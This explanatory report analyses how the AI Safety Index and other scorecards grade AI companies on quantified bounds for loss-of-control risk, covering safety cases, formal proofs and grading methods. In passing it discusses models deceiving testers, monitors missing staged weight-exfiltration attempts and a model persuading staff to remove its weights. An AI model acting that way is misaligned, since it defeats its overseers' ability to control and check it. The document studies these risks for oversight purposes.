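### Safety cases with probabilities attached

A safety case, the structured argument that Google DeepMind's researchers have proposed as a basis for release decisions, can contain a bound in two ways. The company can put a probability inside the claim, as in "the yearly chance of escape is below 1 in 10,000". It can also put a probability on the whole argument, as in "we are 95% confident that this argument is sound". Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to the record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are right 19 times out of 20. A reader needs both the claim and the company's confidence in the argument for it.

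The second probability can matter far more than the first. Suppose the company is 95% confident in its argument for 1 in 10,000, and suppose that if the argument is wrong, the risk is really 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

which is six times the published number. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument has a flaw. Improving the safeguards until the claim said 1 in a million would barely change the total, and only a more trustworthy argument would bring it down. For a limit as low as Russell's, the company would have to be almost certain of every link in its reasoning.

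High confidence in a safety case is difficult to reach because doubts about its components add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, they would have been only about 70% confident in the conclusion (0.95 to the power of seven). A full safety case might have 70 components, and each would need about 99.93% confidence. The researchers doubted that anyone could reach even 99.3% for components that are judgements about the future.

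One possible way to make a bound more credible is to support the same claim with several different arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. A company might argue that its model is unable to escape, and also that it would be caught if it tried. But both arguments could rest on the same tests, and a model that deceived the testers would undermine both.

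Engineers in other industries rarely have to assign all these probabilities themselves. Barrett and colleagues note that carmakers and aircraft software makers have standards that specify how much checking each level of risk requires. Because these standards are based on long experience, following them justifies the probability. Frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide alone how much checking is enough.

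*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, describes a published outline of a safety case, an argument that safeguards suffice to deploy a powerful and possibly misaligned AI, but adds that nobody has demonstrated one. Jackson and colleagues think safety cases and risk models need each other. The safety case organises the argument and shows what depends on what, while the risk model supplies the probabilities.

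### Proof

Proof would avoid most of these problems, because a theorem covers every case and not just the ones that somebody tested. Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- a world model, as described in the first section, which also has to include the uncertainty about the system's effects
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
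- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a provable limit on the probability, that the system meets the specification in that world model, in a form that others can check

For an AI that controls the temperature of a chemical tank, the world model would be a set of equations for how the heater and the cooling water change the temperature. The specification would be that the tank never goes above 200°C. The verifier would prove that no command the AI can give, from any permitted starting temperature, can take the tank past that limit. Because the proof covers everything the AI could do, it holds whatever the AI's goals are and whether or not the AI knows it is being tested. This is a large advantage over testing if the AI is deceptive.

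For loss of control, each component is much harder to build. A specification such as "never cause serious harm to a person" needs mathematical definitions of harm and of causation. Dalrymple and colleagues say proposals for these exist but neither is easy to formalise in general. The world model would have to cover computers, institutions and the people the AI might persuade. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be deliberately pessimistic where knowledge is missing, as an engineer assumes the weakest steel. That helps, but if the model assumes anyone might do anything the AI suggests, nothing useful can be proved safe.

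Doubts about the world model also limit how low the bound can go. If the proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the world model leaves out something decisive, the best overall limit is about 1 in 1,000. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviewed 163 works and concluded that accurate prediction does not by itself establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models with measurable error. If that worked outside simple environments, a company could add the measured error to its bound instead of guessing. The proposal is still mostly a research programme.

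#### The objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson has argued that formal verification cannot work for most of the dangers people worry about. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a prover could start from. Even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the world to derive strong guarantees about what an AI will do in it. He says engineers have known these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that its advocates have mostly dismissed them.

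Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has worked on safety at Anthropic, made a similar case in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself, partly because generally capable AI would outcompete systems restricted to that use.

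Defenders of the approach accept many of the sceptics' points, including that the rarity of formal methods in industry is some evidence that they are difficult to use. But they expect adversaries to become so much more powerful within a decade that ordinary testing will not be enough. They also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and point out that sceptics have underrated formal methods since at least 1979, when three leading computer scientists published a well-known attack on program verification.

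The replies deal well with the cost of proofs but only weakly with Dickson's main point. An AI that proves theorems a thousand times faster will still need someone to tell it how cells or people behave. Cheap proofs could change a great deal for systems that people built and whose rules they know, such as software and computer chips.

The best-known formally verified system is seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code, whose original proof took about 20 person-years. In 2023, chip designers reported proving a circuit's double-precision division correct in 7.5 hours of computing, after splitting the problem into smaller parts. They still rely on large numbers of random tests to check a complete chip. By 2026 no one had proved anything comparable about the general behaviour of a frontier model, which has at least hundreds of billions of numerical weights and no precise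 specification of what it should do.

Leading companies had published little research on the idea either, at least up to mid-2024. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Two were about "safety by design", the category that includes formal proofs. The researchers didn't expect the companies to gain much more incentive to do such work.

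Verified software could still support part of a bound. A company could prove that the program isolating its agents from the internet passes on only approved messages. That would replace one guess in the event chain with near certainty, assuming the hardware works as described. The proof would not cover a model that persuades an employee to remove its weights from the building.

### What a company could have claimed in 2026

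A company in 2026 could have published a sound upper limit on how often its model shows a clearly defined bad behavior in tests, down to about one in a million per task if it could afford several million tests. It could have published the highest plausible rate at which its monitor misses staged attacks, which is probably the most useful of the attainable numbers. It could also have published a proof about a small, critical piece of its security software, and a risk model for a few named scenarios, as long as it gave the model's ranges and did not present the result as the total risk.

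Put together for the company with a million internal tasks, a statement might look like this, again with invented figures:

*In 3,000 staged attempts to copy the model's weights, our monitor missed none, so we are 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts of these kinds. A real attempt might be cleverer, and our experts put the miss rate for those between 2% and 50%. On that basis our middle estimate is one escape in 500 years. We cannot rule out a yearly risk of 1 in 22, or of one in three if our errors all point the same way. These figures cover the copying of weights and no other route to losing control. They lapse if we change the model or switch off the monitor.*

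A company would need some courage to publish that, because the final limit looks terrible even though the tested miss rate looks excellent. Almost all of the difference comes from the company's uncertainty about how a more intelligent model would behave. But publishing it would let readers dispute every figure.

A company could not credibly state a low limit on the total yearly risk from a frontier model, such as 1 in 10,000. Test results depend on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it, risk models leave out routes to harm that nobody has thought of, and proofs need a world model that nobody can write. The exception would be a model too weak to plan or hide an escape. A company could base its limit on that weakness, but the argument gets harder to make with each more capable model. Russell's limit of one in a hundred million was even harder to support, because it would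 require a method that doesn't depend on observing the model's good behaviour. Proof was the only candidate, and it had not been made to work beyond software and circuits.

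## How other scorecards grade the same companies on quantified risk

An empty cell in the AI Safety Index might reflect how the Institute's staff designed the column more than what the companies published. Other organisations have graded the same companies by other methods. SaferAI, the nonprofit whose risk models appeared in the previous section, gives partial credit for incomplete numbers. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a rubric in 2024 with seven criteria, none of them specifically about numbers. AI Lab Watch has no separate category for numbers either.

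SaferAI's work is the closest comparison, and its results are largely consistent with the Index. SaferAI assessed the 2025 safety frameworks of 12 companies and found that none had stated what probability of severe harm it would accept.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024 and graded each company out of 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post introducing the system, defined strong risk management as a grade above 4 and concluded that every company was far below that. For these first ratings, SaferAI considered all public documents, including research papers and system cards. In 2025 it graded only safety frameworks and switched to percentages. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that the July 2025 ratings covered 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 35%, followed by OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%),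 Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%).

The fullest account of the method comes from SaferAI's own researchers, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted their 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each criterion gets one of seven scores:

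- 0%: the framework doesn't mention it
- 10%: a bare acknowledgement
- 25%: partly addressed, with few details
- 50%: a structured approach with important gaps
- 75%: substantial detail and only minor gaps
- 90%: comprehensive
- 100%: exemplary

The steps on the scale are smaller at the ends because the researchers thought that distinguishing nothing from almost nothing required more precision than distinguishing between two middling answers. A definite commitment ("we will") scores higher than a tentative one ("we may consider").

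One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. A company that disagrees with a score can therefore point to the sentence it thinks they misread, which is not possible with the Index's confidential grades.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good, so a company could score well even if its threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third.

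Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. For the five companies above, they are close to the July 2025 ratings. xAI's score fell the most, to 16%. xAI had revised its framework in August 2025, replacing many instances of "would" with "may". Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, before it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so current scores may differ.

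### The criteria that require numbers

SaferAI wants each company to begin with a risk tolerance, its term for a risk threshold. The paper's glossary gives the example of a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. The company should then set pairs of thresholds, one for how dangerous a model is, usually measured by its abilities, and one for how well the safeguards must work once a model becomes that dangerous. For instance, a company could require that attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help succeed less than 1% of the time.

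Five of the 65 criteria explicitly require numbers. Each one's share of the total score is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the categories that contain it. For example, the criterion for attaching probabilities to a risk tolerance counts for one third of 80% of 35% of 25%, or 2.3% of the total.

| What SaferAI looks for | Share of total score | Companies scoring above 0%, out of 12 | Best score |
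|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance with a probability attached to a described harm | 2.3% | 3 | 10% |
| Risk tolerance with numbers for both probability and severity | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Numerical danger thresholds | 2.2% | 8 | 25% |
| Numerical standard for keeping the model contained | 0.9% | 2 | 50% |
| Numerical standard for safeguards against misuse | 0.9% | 2 | 10% |

Together they make up about 8.6% of the total, so a company that gave no numbers could in theory still score 91%. A company that copied the best numerical practice found anywhere in the industry would earn about 1.3 of those 8.6 points, or 15%. Stelling and colleagues did the same calculation for all 65 criteria and got 54%, which they call the peer ceiling. Companies could therefore improve a great deal overall by copying one another, but very little in how they quantify risk.

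The researchers see a similar pattern in the groups as a whole. Governance has the highest peer ceiling, 75%, against a median of 20%. They suggest that good practices exist, since banks have long had risk committees, but that most AI companies haven't adopted them. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, 39%, possibly because the methods don't exist yet. That interpretation is reasonable, but a low ceiling could also mean that every company neglected the same problem.

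Companies differ only slightly on the numerical criteria. Of the 60 scores (five criteria for each of 12 companies), 45 are zero, ten are 10%, four are 25% and one is 50%. If SaferAI had used yes-or-no grades instead of a scale, counting any credit as a yes would have given 15 yeses, while requiring at least 50% would have given one.

The best of the 60 scores went to Google DeepMind, for linking its thresholds to security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. These numbered levels rank defences by how capable an attacker they can withstand. They don't give the probability of theft, so even this score doesn't represent a measured risk.

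Every company scored zero on three criteria: a fully numerical risk tolerance, an explanation for accepting more risk than other industries do, and a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. No company scored above 10% on processes for discovering unknown risks, and the median score on measures against loss of control was 6%.

#### Where a bound would fit

Even a perfect score for risk tolerance wouldn't amount to a bound. The SaferAI criterion closest to a bound requires a company to justify, with a stated level of confidence, that its pairs of thresholds keep the remaining risk below its tolerance. If the tolerance were a probability, a successful justification would be a bound. This criterion counts for about 3.3% of the total. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, without giving a probability, mainly because it explained how its security levels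 related to particular threats.

Google DeepMind also excluded misalignment from its risk tolerance, and misalignment is the kind of risk that the Index's column is about. In the version that Stelling and colleagues graded, the company called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and set no acceptance criteria for them. It still got the best score for justifying its thresholds.

SaferAI's numerical criteria focus less on loss of control than the column does. The containment standard covers a model copying itself out as well as theft by people, and the danger thresholds can include autonomous abilities. But SaferAI has no separate numerical criterion for the measures meant to stop a misaligned model, which it calls assurance processes. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero even for describing what those measures should achieve.

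### OpenAI on a stepped scale and in a yes-or-no column

OpenAI earned more from the five numerical criteria than any other company, so it is a good test of what the two kinds of grading reveal. Stelling and colleagues graded its Preparedness Framework as follows:

| What OpenAI had published | Criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Tolerance with a probability | 10% |
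| No probability for that harm | Tolerance with both numbers | 0% |
| One self-improvement threshold: a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Numerical danger thresholds | 25% |
| No number for how secure the model must be | Numerical containment standard | 0% |
| Three aims for safeguards against misuse, without measurable targets | Numerical misuse standard | 10% |

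To find what these scores add to OpenAI's total, multiply each by its weight:

2.33 × 0.10 + 2.33 × 0 + 2.19 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0 + 0.85 × 0.10 ≈ 0.87 points.

Full marks would have been worth 8.57 points, so OpenAI lost about 7.7 points for the missing numbers. With those numbers, its total would have been roughly 41% instead of 33%. The Index doesn't publish the figures needed for this calculation.

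In July 2026, the Institute's staff used the same sentence in the quantitative column to sum up OpenAI and Mistral, which had no safety framework. Someone who read only that column would not learn that OpenAI had defined the size of harm it was worried about, or that it had a measurable threshold for self-improvement.

OpenAI has a number for severity but none for probability, and under the stepped scoring, adding one could raise its total. Suppose it announced that it would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing severe harm, a figure invented for this example. If SaferAI gave that full marks on both tolerance criteria, OpenAI's total would rise by 4.4 points to about 37%, overtaking Anthropic. Choosing the figure and defending it in public would be harder than announcing it.

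Saying how much risk it accepts probably wouldn't fill OpenAI's cell in the Index, because OpenAI still wouldn't have shown how much risk there is. The Index column is stricter in this respect. This is useful because the threshold that earned OpenAI 25% for numerical thresholds only measures how fast research is going, and a reader might take that score to mean OpenAI is a quarter of the way to a bound on risk.

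If OpenAI published a bound on the risk of escape in a system card, the Institute's staff could count it, because they look at all public documents. SaferAI would give no credit for it until OpenAI wrote it into its framework. SaferAI's rule is sensible because a system card describes one model at one time, while a framework is a lasting commitment. But a system card is a natural place for a risk estimate that has to be recalculated with each new model.

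A stepped scale is also better at showing when a company moves backwards. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework described a dangerous speed-up in AI research as, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version compared it only to "historical rates". Partly because of this change, Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's scores for defining thresholds and risk tolerance. Both versions would have had the same entry in a column for quantitative safety plans.

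### The Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria in three categories, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete:

- Effectiveness: credibility (would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?) and robustness (does it allow for uncertainty?)
- Adherence: feasibility, compliance, and whether the people responsible have the power to carry it out
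- Assurance: transparency and outside scrutiny

Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F, including E, which the Index does not use. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal and that the company's effort is clearly in proportion to the stakes. A C means that the effort falls just short of being proportionate, and an F means that it falls far short.

Alaga and colleagues' rubric considers quantified risk mostly under credibility, which covers the evidence behind a company's risk thresholds, tests and safeguards. A well-supported bound on risk would be excellent evidence, but a good argument without one could also satisfy a grader. The researchers mention quantitative risk thresholds, which combine likelihood and severity, as something that frameworks could add. The rubric doesn't award steps for quantification or record whether it is present, so a bound has no fixed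 weight. The seven criteria are also unweighted, which the researchers list as a limitation because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important.

The rubric's standard could still be very demanding. Alaga and colleagues wrote that credibility need not follow current best practice, and that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until they can be formally verified as safe. A grader who took that view would want something close to the guarantee in the Index's 2024 description of an A, while another grader could give a high grade for careful testing.

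Graders would also have to decide what "an acceptable level" of risk is. Alaga and colleagues note that there is no universal standard, so each company sets its own. If a company has not said how much risk it accepts, a grader must supply a figure or judge without one, and two graders using different figures could give the same framework a B and an E. If the company published its tolerance, graders could use the same figure, though they might still disagree about the grade.

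Alaga and colleagues suggested three ways to apply the rubric. Outside researchers could fill in a survey, the method closest to what the Index's reviewers do. In a Delphi study, they would grade separately, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades. Or an auditor could get access to confidential documents and key staff. An audit would make the biggest difference to grades for quantified risk, because a company's unpublished estimate could count, whereas the Index's column covers only public plans.

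The grades printed with the rubric are for five unnamed sample frameworks and only illustrate the format, so they can't confirm or contradict the Index's grades.

### AI Lab Watch and the rankings

AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven companies in July 2025 on seven weighted categories. Anthropic came first with 27% and DeepSeek last with 1%. No category is specifically about quantified risk, so the published table does not show how much credit a company would get for a numerical risk estimate. Preventing harm from scheming models, which makes up 21% of the total, is the category closest to loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 8% on it, Anthropic 3% and the other five companies 2% each.

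Google DeepMind also led on planning, with 26% against Anthropic's 14% and OpenAI's zero. In the same month, the Index's reviewers put Anthropic slightly ahead of Google DeepMind on existential safety and gave OpenAI a failing grade. The two scorecards have different leaders, but both rate even the leader as badly prepared.

Five companies appear in all three sets of grades:

| Company | SaferAI, 2025 frameworks | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Index, safety frameworks, July 2026 | Index, existential safety, July 2026 |
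|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | D |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | C- | F |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | D | F |

Anthropic is first or joint first in every column, and xAI is last or joint last. The rankings differ mostly for the companies in between. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind in SaferAI's assessment but is far behind it in AI Lab Watch's. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to their focus on written commitments. Meta's framework was more explicit about how harm could happen and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind got no credit for its larger body of safety research.

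This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scorecards share material. The Future of Life Institute took the four indicators in the Index's safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence behind them. The Institute's reviewers did their own grading, but if SaferAI misread a company's framework, the mistake could affect both SaferAI's score and the Index's grade. The Index's existential safety domain also uses AI Lab Watch's count of research publications.

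SaferAI and the Institute both want companies to quantify risk, so neither is neutral about how much a missing number matters. It is easier to check whether a number is missing, because the frameworks are public and SaferAI published the passages it relied on.

In the safety frameworks domain, the Index's reviewers also complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative, a weakness the Institute says goes back to earlier editions. The Institute recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable and tie them to levels of risk. A company that avoids numbers could therefore lose marks in two domains, for lacking quantitative thresholds under safety frameworks and quantitative bounds under existential safety.

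The scorecards differ most in how harshly they grade. The Index gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, which means an average of at least 2.7 out of 4.3, or 63% of the maximum. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34% on the same four topics. Anthropic rewrote its framework between the two assessments, but the new version included the weaker pause commitment that the Index's reviewers criticised, so the changes are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Stelling and colleagues measured companies against an ideal that they describe as aspirational, and gave no credit for what a framework left out. The Index's reviewers could decide for themselves how good a framework had to be to deserve a B.

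## Is the criterion a fair measure or a verdict fixed in advance?

In July 2026 all nine companies had the same entry under "Quantitative Safety Plan". A critic of the Index could say that the column is useless for comparing companies, that no company could have met the criterion, and that the people behind it had made up their minds years earlier. A defender could say that the column accurately records that the companies are taking an enormous risk which none of them has publicly measured. Both are partly right.

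### Nine identical entries

As an indicator, the column on quantitative safety guarantees would have failed the Future of Life Institute's 2024 rule that indicators should show "meaningful differences in safety practices". In July 2026 the institute still left out spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights because companies rarely disclose it, even though it matters a great deal. No company discloses a bound on the risk of losing control either, but reviewers saw the column on guarantees beside the evidence on strategy.

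Identical entries do affect grades, though unevenly. Suppose a reviewer gives the column a weight w, gives every company zero for it, and grades everything else in the domain at x. Then

grade = (1 − w) × x.

With a hypothetical weight of 25% and a zero for every company, a company that earned a C (2.0) on the other criteria would get 1.5, a D+. A D (1.0) would become 0.75, a D-, and a zero would stay a zero. The companies would keep the same order, but the gap between the best and worst would shrink by a quarter. The criterion would therefore lower grades most for the companies that did best on everything else, and Anthropic would lose more than Mistral. That is an odd way for a safety criterion to work, and it will happen whenever every company fails it.

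The Institute's answer is that its scales use "absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings", so a failure shared by every company still counts. The Index should record such a failure even though it doesn't help readers choose between companies.

This is a good answer when somebody could have passed. The same edition has a clear case of it. One of its risk assessment indicators covers human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much an AI model helps people to do harm. In July 2026 the staff found that no company had run one on the flagship model under review, and a reviewer called the gap "a big threat vector". Yet the 2024 grading sheet had listed uplift studies at three of the six companies:

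- Anthropic had given 30 people ten hours to answer harmful biology questions, some with its model and some with only a search engine.
- OpenAI had asked 44 experts with doctorates to compare a model's answers on biological risk with answers from human specialists.
- Meta had run a hacking challenge with 62 of its own staff.

Companies have run these trials before but didn't run them for their newest models, so the nine blanks here are evidence about their conduct. No company has bounded the risk of losing control, so nine blanks in that column could mean that the companies neglected the task or that no one can do it.

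### Russell's statement of December 2024

Stuart Russell, one of the graders, had said publicly that the criterion might be impossible for any company to meet. *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), the press release for the first edition, quotes him as saying that nothing the companies were doing under the name of safety gave "any kind of quantitative guarantee". He did not think a guarantee looked possible for "giant black boxes trained on unimaginably vast quantities of data", and he expected the problem to get harder as the systems grew. He said the current direction of the technology might never support the guarantees that safety requires, "in which case it's really a dead end".

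That edition's grading scale reserved an A for "strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophe. So the Institute asked for something that one of its own panelists thought no company could provide with the technology all six were using. But removing the A from the existential safety scale would not have changed any company's grade, because the best grade in any domain was a B- in 2024 and a B+ in July 2026.

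The problem was lower on the 2024 grading scale, where grades were forecasts of whether a company's strategy would work. A reviewer who believes the whole approach is a dead end cannot honestly forecast that it will probably work, which a C required, so the highest grade they can give is a D, whatever the company has published. That reviewer's view of the technology would fix the grade in advance.

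Not every reviewer graded that way. Anthropic averaged 1.57 in the domain, which is above a D+, so at least one reviewer must have given it a C- or better. The July 2026 scale also has less of this problem because most of it describes the quality of a company's plans. A reviewer can award a C on that scale without believing that anyone will solve alignment, though no company's average reached a C.

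### Whether a standard nobody meets can be the right one

Defenders of the criterion can argue that the size of the danger sets the standard, whether or not anyone can meet it, and they can quote the companies on how large the danger is. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* calls reducing that risk "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The 2024 edition of the index reports that leading figures at every American company it graded, except Meta, supported an open letter from the same organisation. One of the two companies that filled in that year's survey ticked "very concerned" for human extinction caused by AI.

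With stakes like these, a risk that sounds small is not small. There are about 8 billion people. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 means

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000

expected deaths a year. At Russell's preferred limit of one in a hundred million the figure is 80. A person who starts from the companies' own description of the danger will find it hard to say that a strict limit is unreasonable, and "we don't know how to show that it's met" is no reason to relax it. A regulator doesn't approve a drug because the trial would be too difficult to run. David Krueger, who initiated the extinction statement and has sat on every panel, said in the 2024 press release that it was "horrifying" for companies whose leaders predict such an outcome to have no strategy to avert it.

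I would not call this argument decisive, for a reason that has to do with whom it addresses.

Holding companies to their own words works only for those that accept that AI poses extreme risks. In 2024 the reviewers marked Meta down because its leaders repeatedly dismissed such risks, and in 2026 they wrote that Mistral's leaders downplay them. Neither company contradicts itself by having no plan for a catastrophe it doesn't expect. To fail them fairly, a reviewer has to argue that the danger is real without relying on the companies' own statements.

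The argument also changes the meaning of the grade. If no developer can meet the standard with present methods, an F means that a company shouldn't be building AI this way at all. That is a coherent judgement on conduct, since the company chooses to keep building. But the company can then improve its grade only by stopping or by changing its technology, and Anthropic would reply, as with its pause commitment, that less careful rivals would carry on.

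### An estimate is easier than a proof

Much of the disagreement over whether any company could pass comes from confusing a guarantee with a bound. Russell was talking about a guarantee, but the column's heading uses the word "bounds". A company could have published a bound in 2026 if it was willing to publish a high one, such as the 1 in 22 a year in the worked example. The complaint that the criterion is unattainable is therefore right about the 2024 description of an A and about any very low limit, but wrong about the column as worded.

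Question 84 of the 2024 survey was easier still. It asked whether the company would pause development if the risk of a global catastrophe became too high, and if so, what was the highest probability it would accept without pausing. A company needs no new science to answer that, because the number is a decision about how much risk to take. The two companies that filled in the survey, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), left the question blank. Three others sent links instead of answers and OpenAI sent nothing, so the Institute got no figure from any company.

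That blank is probably due to embarrassment, since immature science can't explain it. A company that answered "1%" would have told the public that it was prepared to run a 1 in 100 risk of global catastrophe, while its silent competitors avoided the bad publicity. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to give a number first. The publisher of an index could help by announcing in advance that it will give credit for a candid number, even a bad one. The Institute has published no such rule for its column, so a nervous company has little reason to go first.

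### The graders' earlier views

The Institute wanted numerical limits on AI risk before it looked for them in company documents, and its 2025 proposal would write them into law. It also makes public statements about AI risk while the grading is under way. On 8 June 2026, five days after the staff had sent out the sheets, it responded to Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI by saying that the world was approaching "a runaway to superintelligence". Max Tegmark, then its president, invited the first panel, which included Russell and Yoshua Bengio. All three helped write the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, which argues for the kind of assurance that earned an A that year.

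Russell has continued to warn publicly about AI. The day before the July 2026 edition came out, he told a UN conference that AI systems were "blackmailing, deceiving, launching nuclear weapons in tests", according to a post that Axios quoted. Two days after the edition came out, the Korean newspaper report *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) included his criticism that companies were backing away from promises to release new systems only with adequate safeguards.

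So it matters who graded this domain. Russell could have graded it in every edition, but Bengio only in 2024. The 2024 report calls the graders "technical reviewers" without naming them, and the July 2026 report doesn't name them either.

The 2024 scores narrow down a little who did the grading. Every letter grade is worth a multiple of 0.1, so any total of grades is too. xAI averaged 0.35, which four graders would produce with a total of 1.4 and six with 2.1. Five would need 1.75 and seven 2.45, which are not possible totals, and the nearest possible ones would have rounded to 0.34 or 0.36. So if every grader graded xAI, there were four or six of them. The other companies' scores fit both numbers, six slightly better. If six of the seven panelists graded, at least one of Russell and Bengio must have taken part. If four did, the obvious group is the panel's machine-learning professors, Bengio,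 Russell, Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. That group is a guess, but it's likely that at least one co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper graded companies on a scale with guarantees at the top.

The Institute guards against this by averaging the grades, which works if one grader is stubborn but not if several are. For example, Anthropic's D+ in July 2026 was an average of at least 1.3 and below 1.7, assumed here to come from four graders.

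| Graders who gave an F on principle | Average of the remaining graders | Their grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 to 1.7 | D+ |
| One | 1.73 to 2.27 | C- or C |
| Two | 2.6 to 3.4 | C+ to B+ |

One grader whose view could not be changed would have lowered Anthropic's grade by one or two steps, and two such graders would have lowered it from respectable to poor. As long as individual grades are confidential, nobody outside the Institute can rule out that this happened.

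Some evidence suggests that the panel does not simply reward its favourite research programme. The 2024 grading sheet quoted an xAI announcement that listed formal verification among the company's research interests, to give "formal guarantees for code correctness", including for aspects of AI safety that can be verified. This was closer to the guaranteed safe AI programme than anything the sheet quoted from the other five companies, but xAI had published no accompanying research and received an F. The goal also did not come only from outsiders, since the same sheet quotes Anthropic's hope that interpretability might one day let it "provide strong guarantees of safety".

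The entries can also be checked, since anyone who thinks the staff overlooked a published bound can point to it. The graders' opinions affect only the letter grade, which depends on how much weight each grader gives to the absence of a bound.

The Institute says it preferred academics and people from nonprofits for the panel in order to minimise conflicts of interest. This addresses financial interests, but a professor with no shares in an AI company can still have a theory to defend, and the Institute concedes that panellists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". Adding two or three well-informed sceptics would be better than excluding everyone who has taken a public position on AI catastrophe, which would remove most of the people who have read the evidence closely. The sceptics would probably agree that no company has an explicit strategy. If they still gave Anthropic a C or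 a B, readers would learn how much of the D+ comes from the evidence and how much from the panel's view of the danger.

### What an empty cell is evidence of

A company that keeps its risk bound secret looks the same in the index as one that has no bound, because both leave the cell empty. In the 2024 survey, Zhipu AI answered "Not convenient to disclose" to several questions, including whether it had a risk threshold for releasing model weights. That answer doesn't show whether a threshold exists.

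How much a reader should infer from silence depends on how often companies publish what they have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company in ten has worked out a bound internally, and that only one in five of those would publish it. After a search finds nothing, the chance that a given company has an unpublished bound is

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%.

The empty cell barely changes the probability that the company has a bound, which was 10% before the search. But if nine in ten companies with a bound would publish it, the probability falls to about 1%, and the empty cell is strong evidence that no bound exists.

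A company with a reassuring number it could defend would have every reason to advertise it to customers, regulators and the Institute. One with an alarming number would keep quiet, at its lawyers' insistence. The companies' silence is therefore decent evidence that none has a low bound on the risk that it could defend, but weak evidence that none has tried the calculation.

A worse problem is that the criterion could favor a company that makes up a figure. The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A company that invented a risk of, say, one in a million a year would have an entry on the evidence sheet, while a company that had tried honestly and found no figure it could defend would have none. Reviewers might well see through the invention, but they would have to go against the evidence sheet to do so. The institute's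 staff could prevent this by counting only bounds that come with a method and an outside check.

None of this makes it wrong to insist on publication. Most of the people who would suffer from a loss of control are outside the company, and they can't question an assurance they can't read. But the entry then measures what the public has been told, not how careful the engineers are, which the Index's staff could not have known.

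### What the companies have said

The companies have said little about this. The 2024 edition has an appendix with their responses to the Institute's invitation to take part. OpenAI declined to share anything. Meta sent links about its current models, its security tests and its case for open source. Anthropic sent a longer list, including its essay on AI safety, and said the Institute would find "answers to many of these questions" there. Google DeepMind sorted its links by topic, put existential risk under the same heading as current harms and risk mitigation, and said that it regularly publishes research on possible future safeguards.

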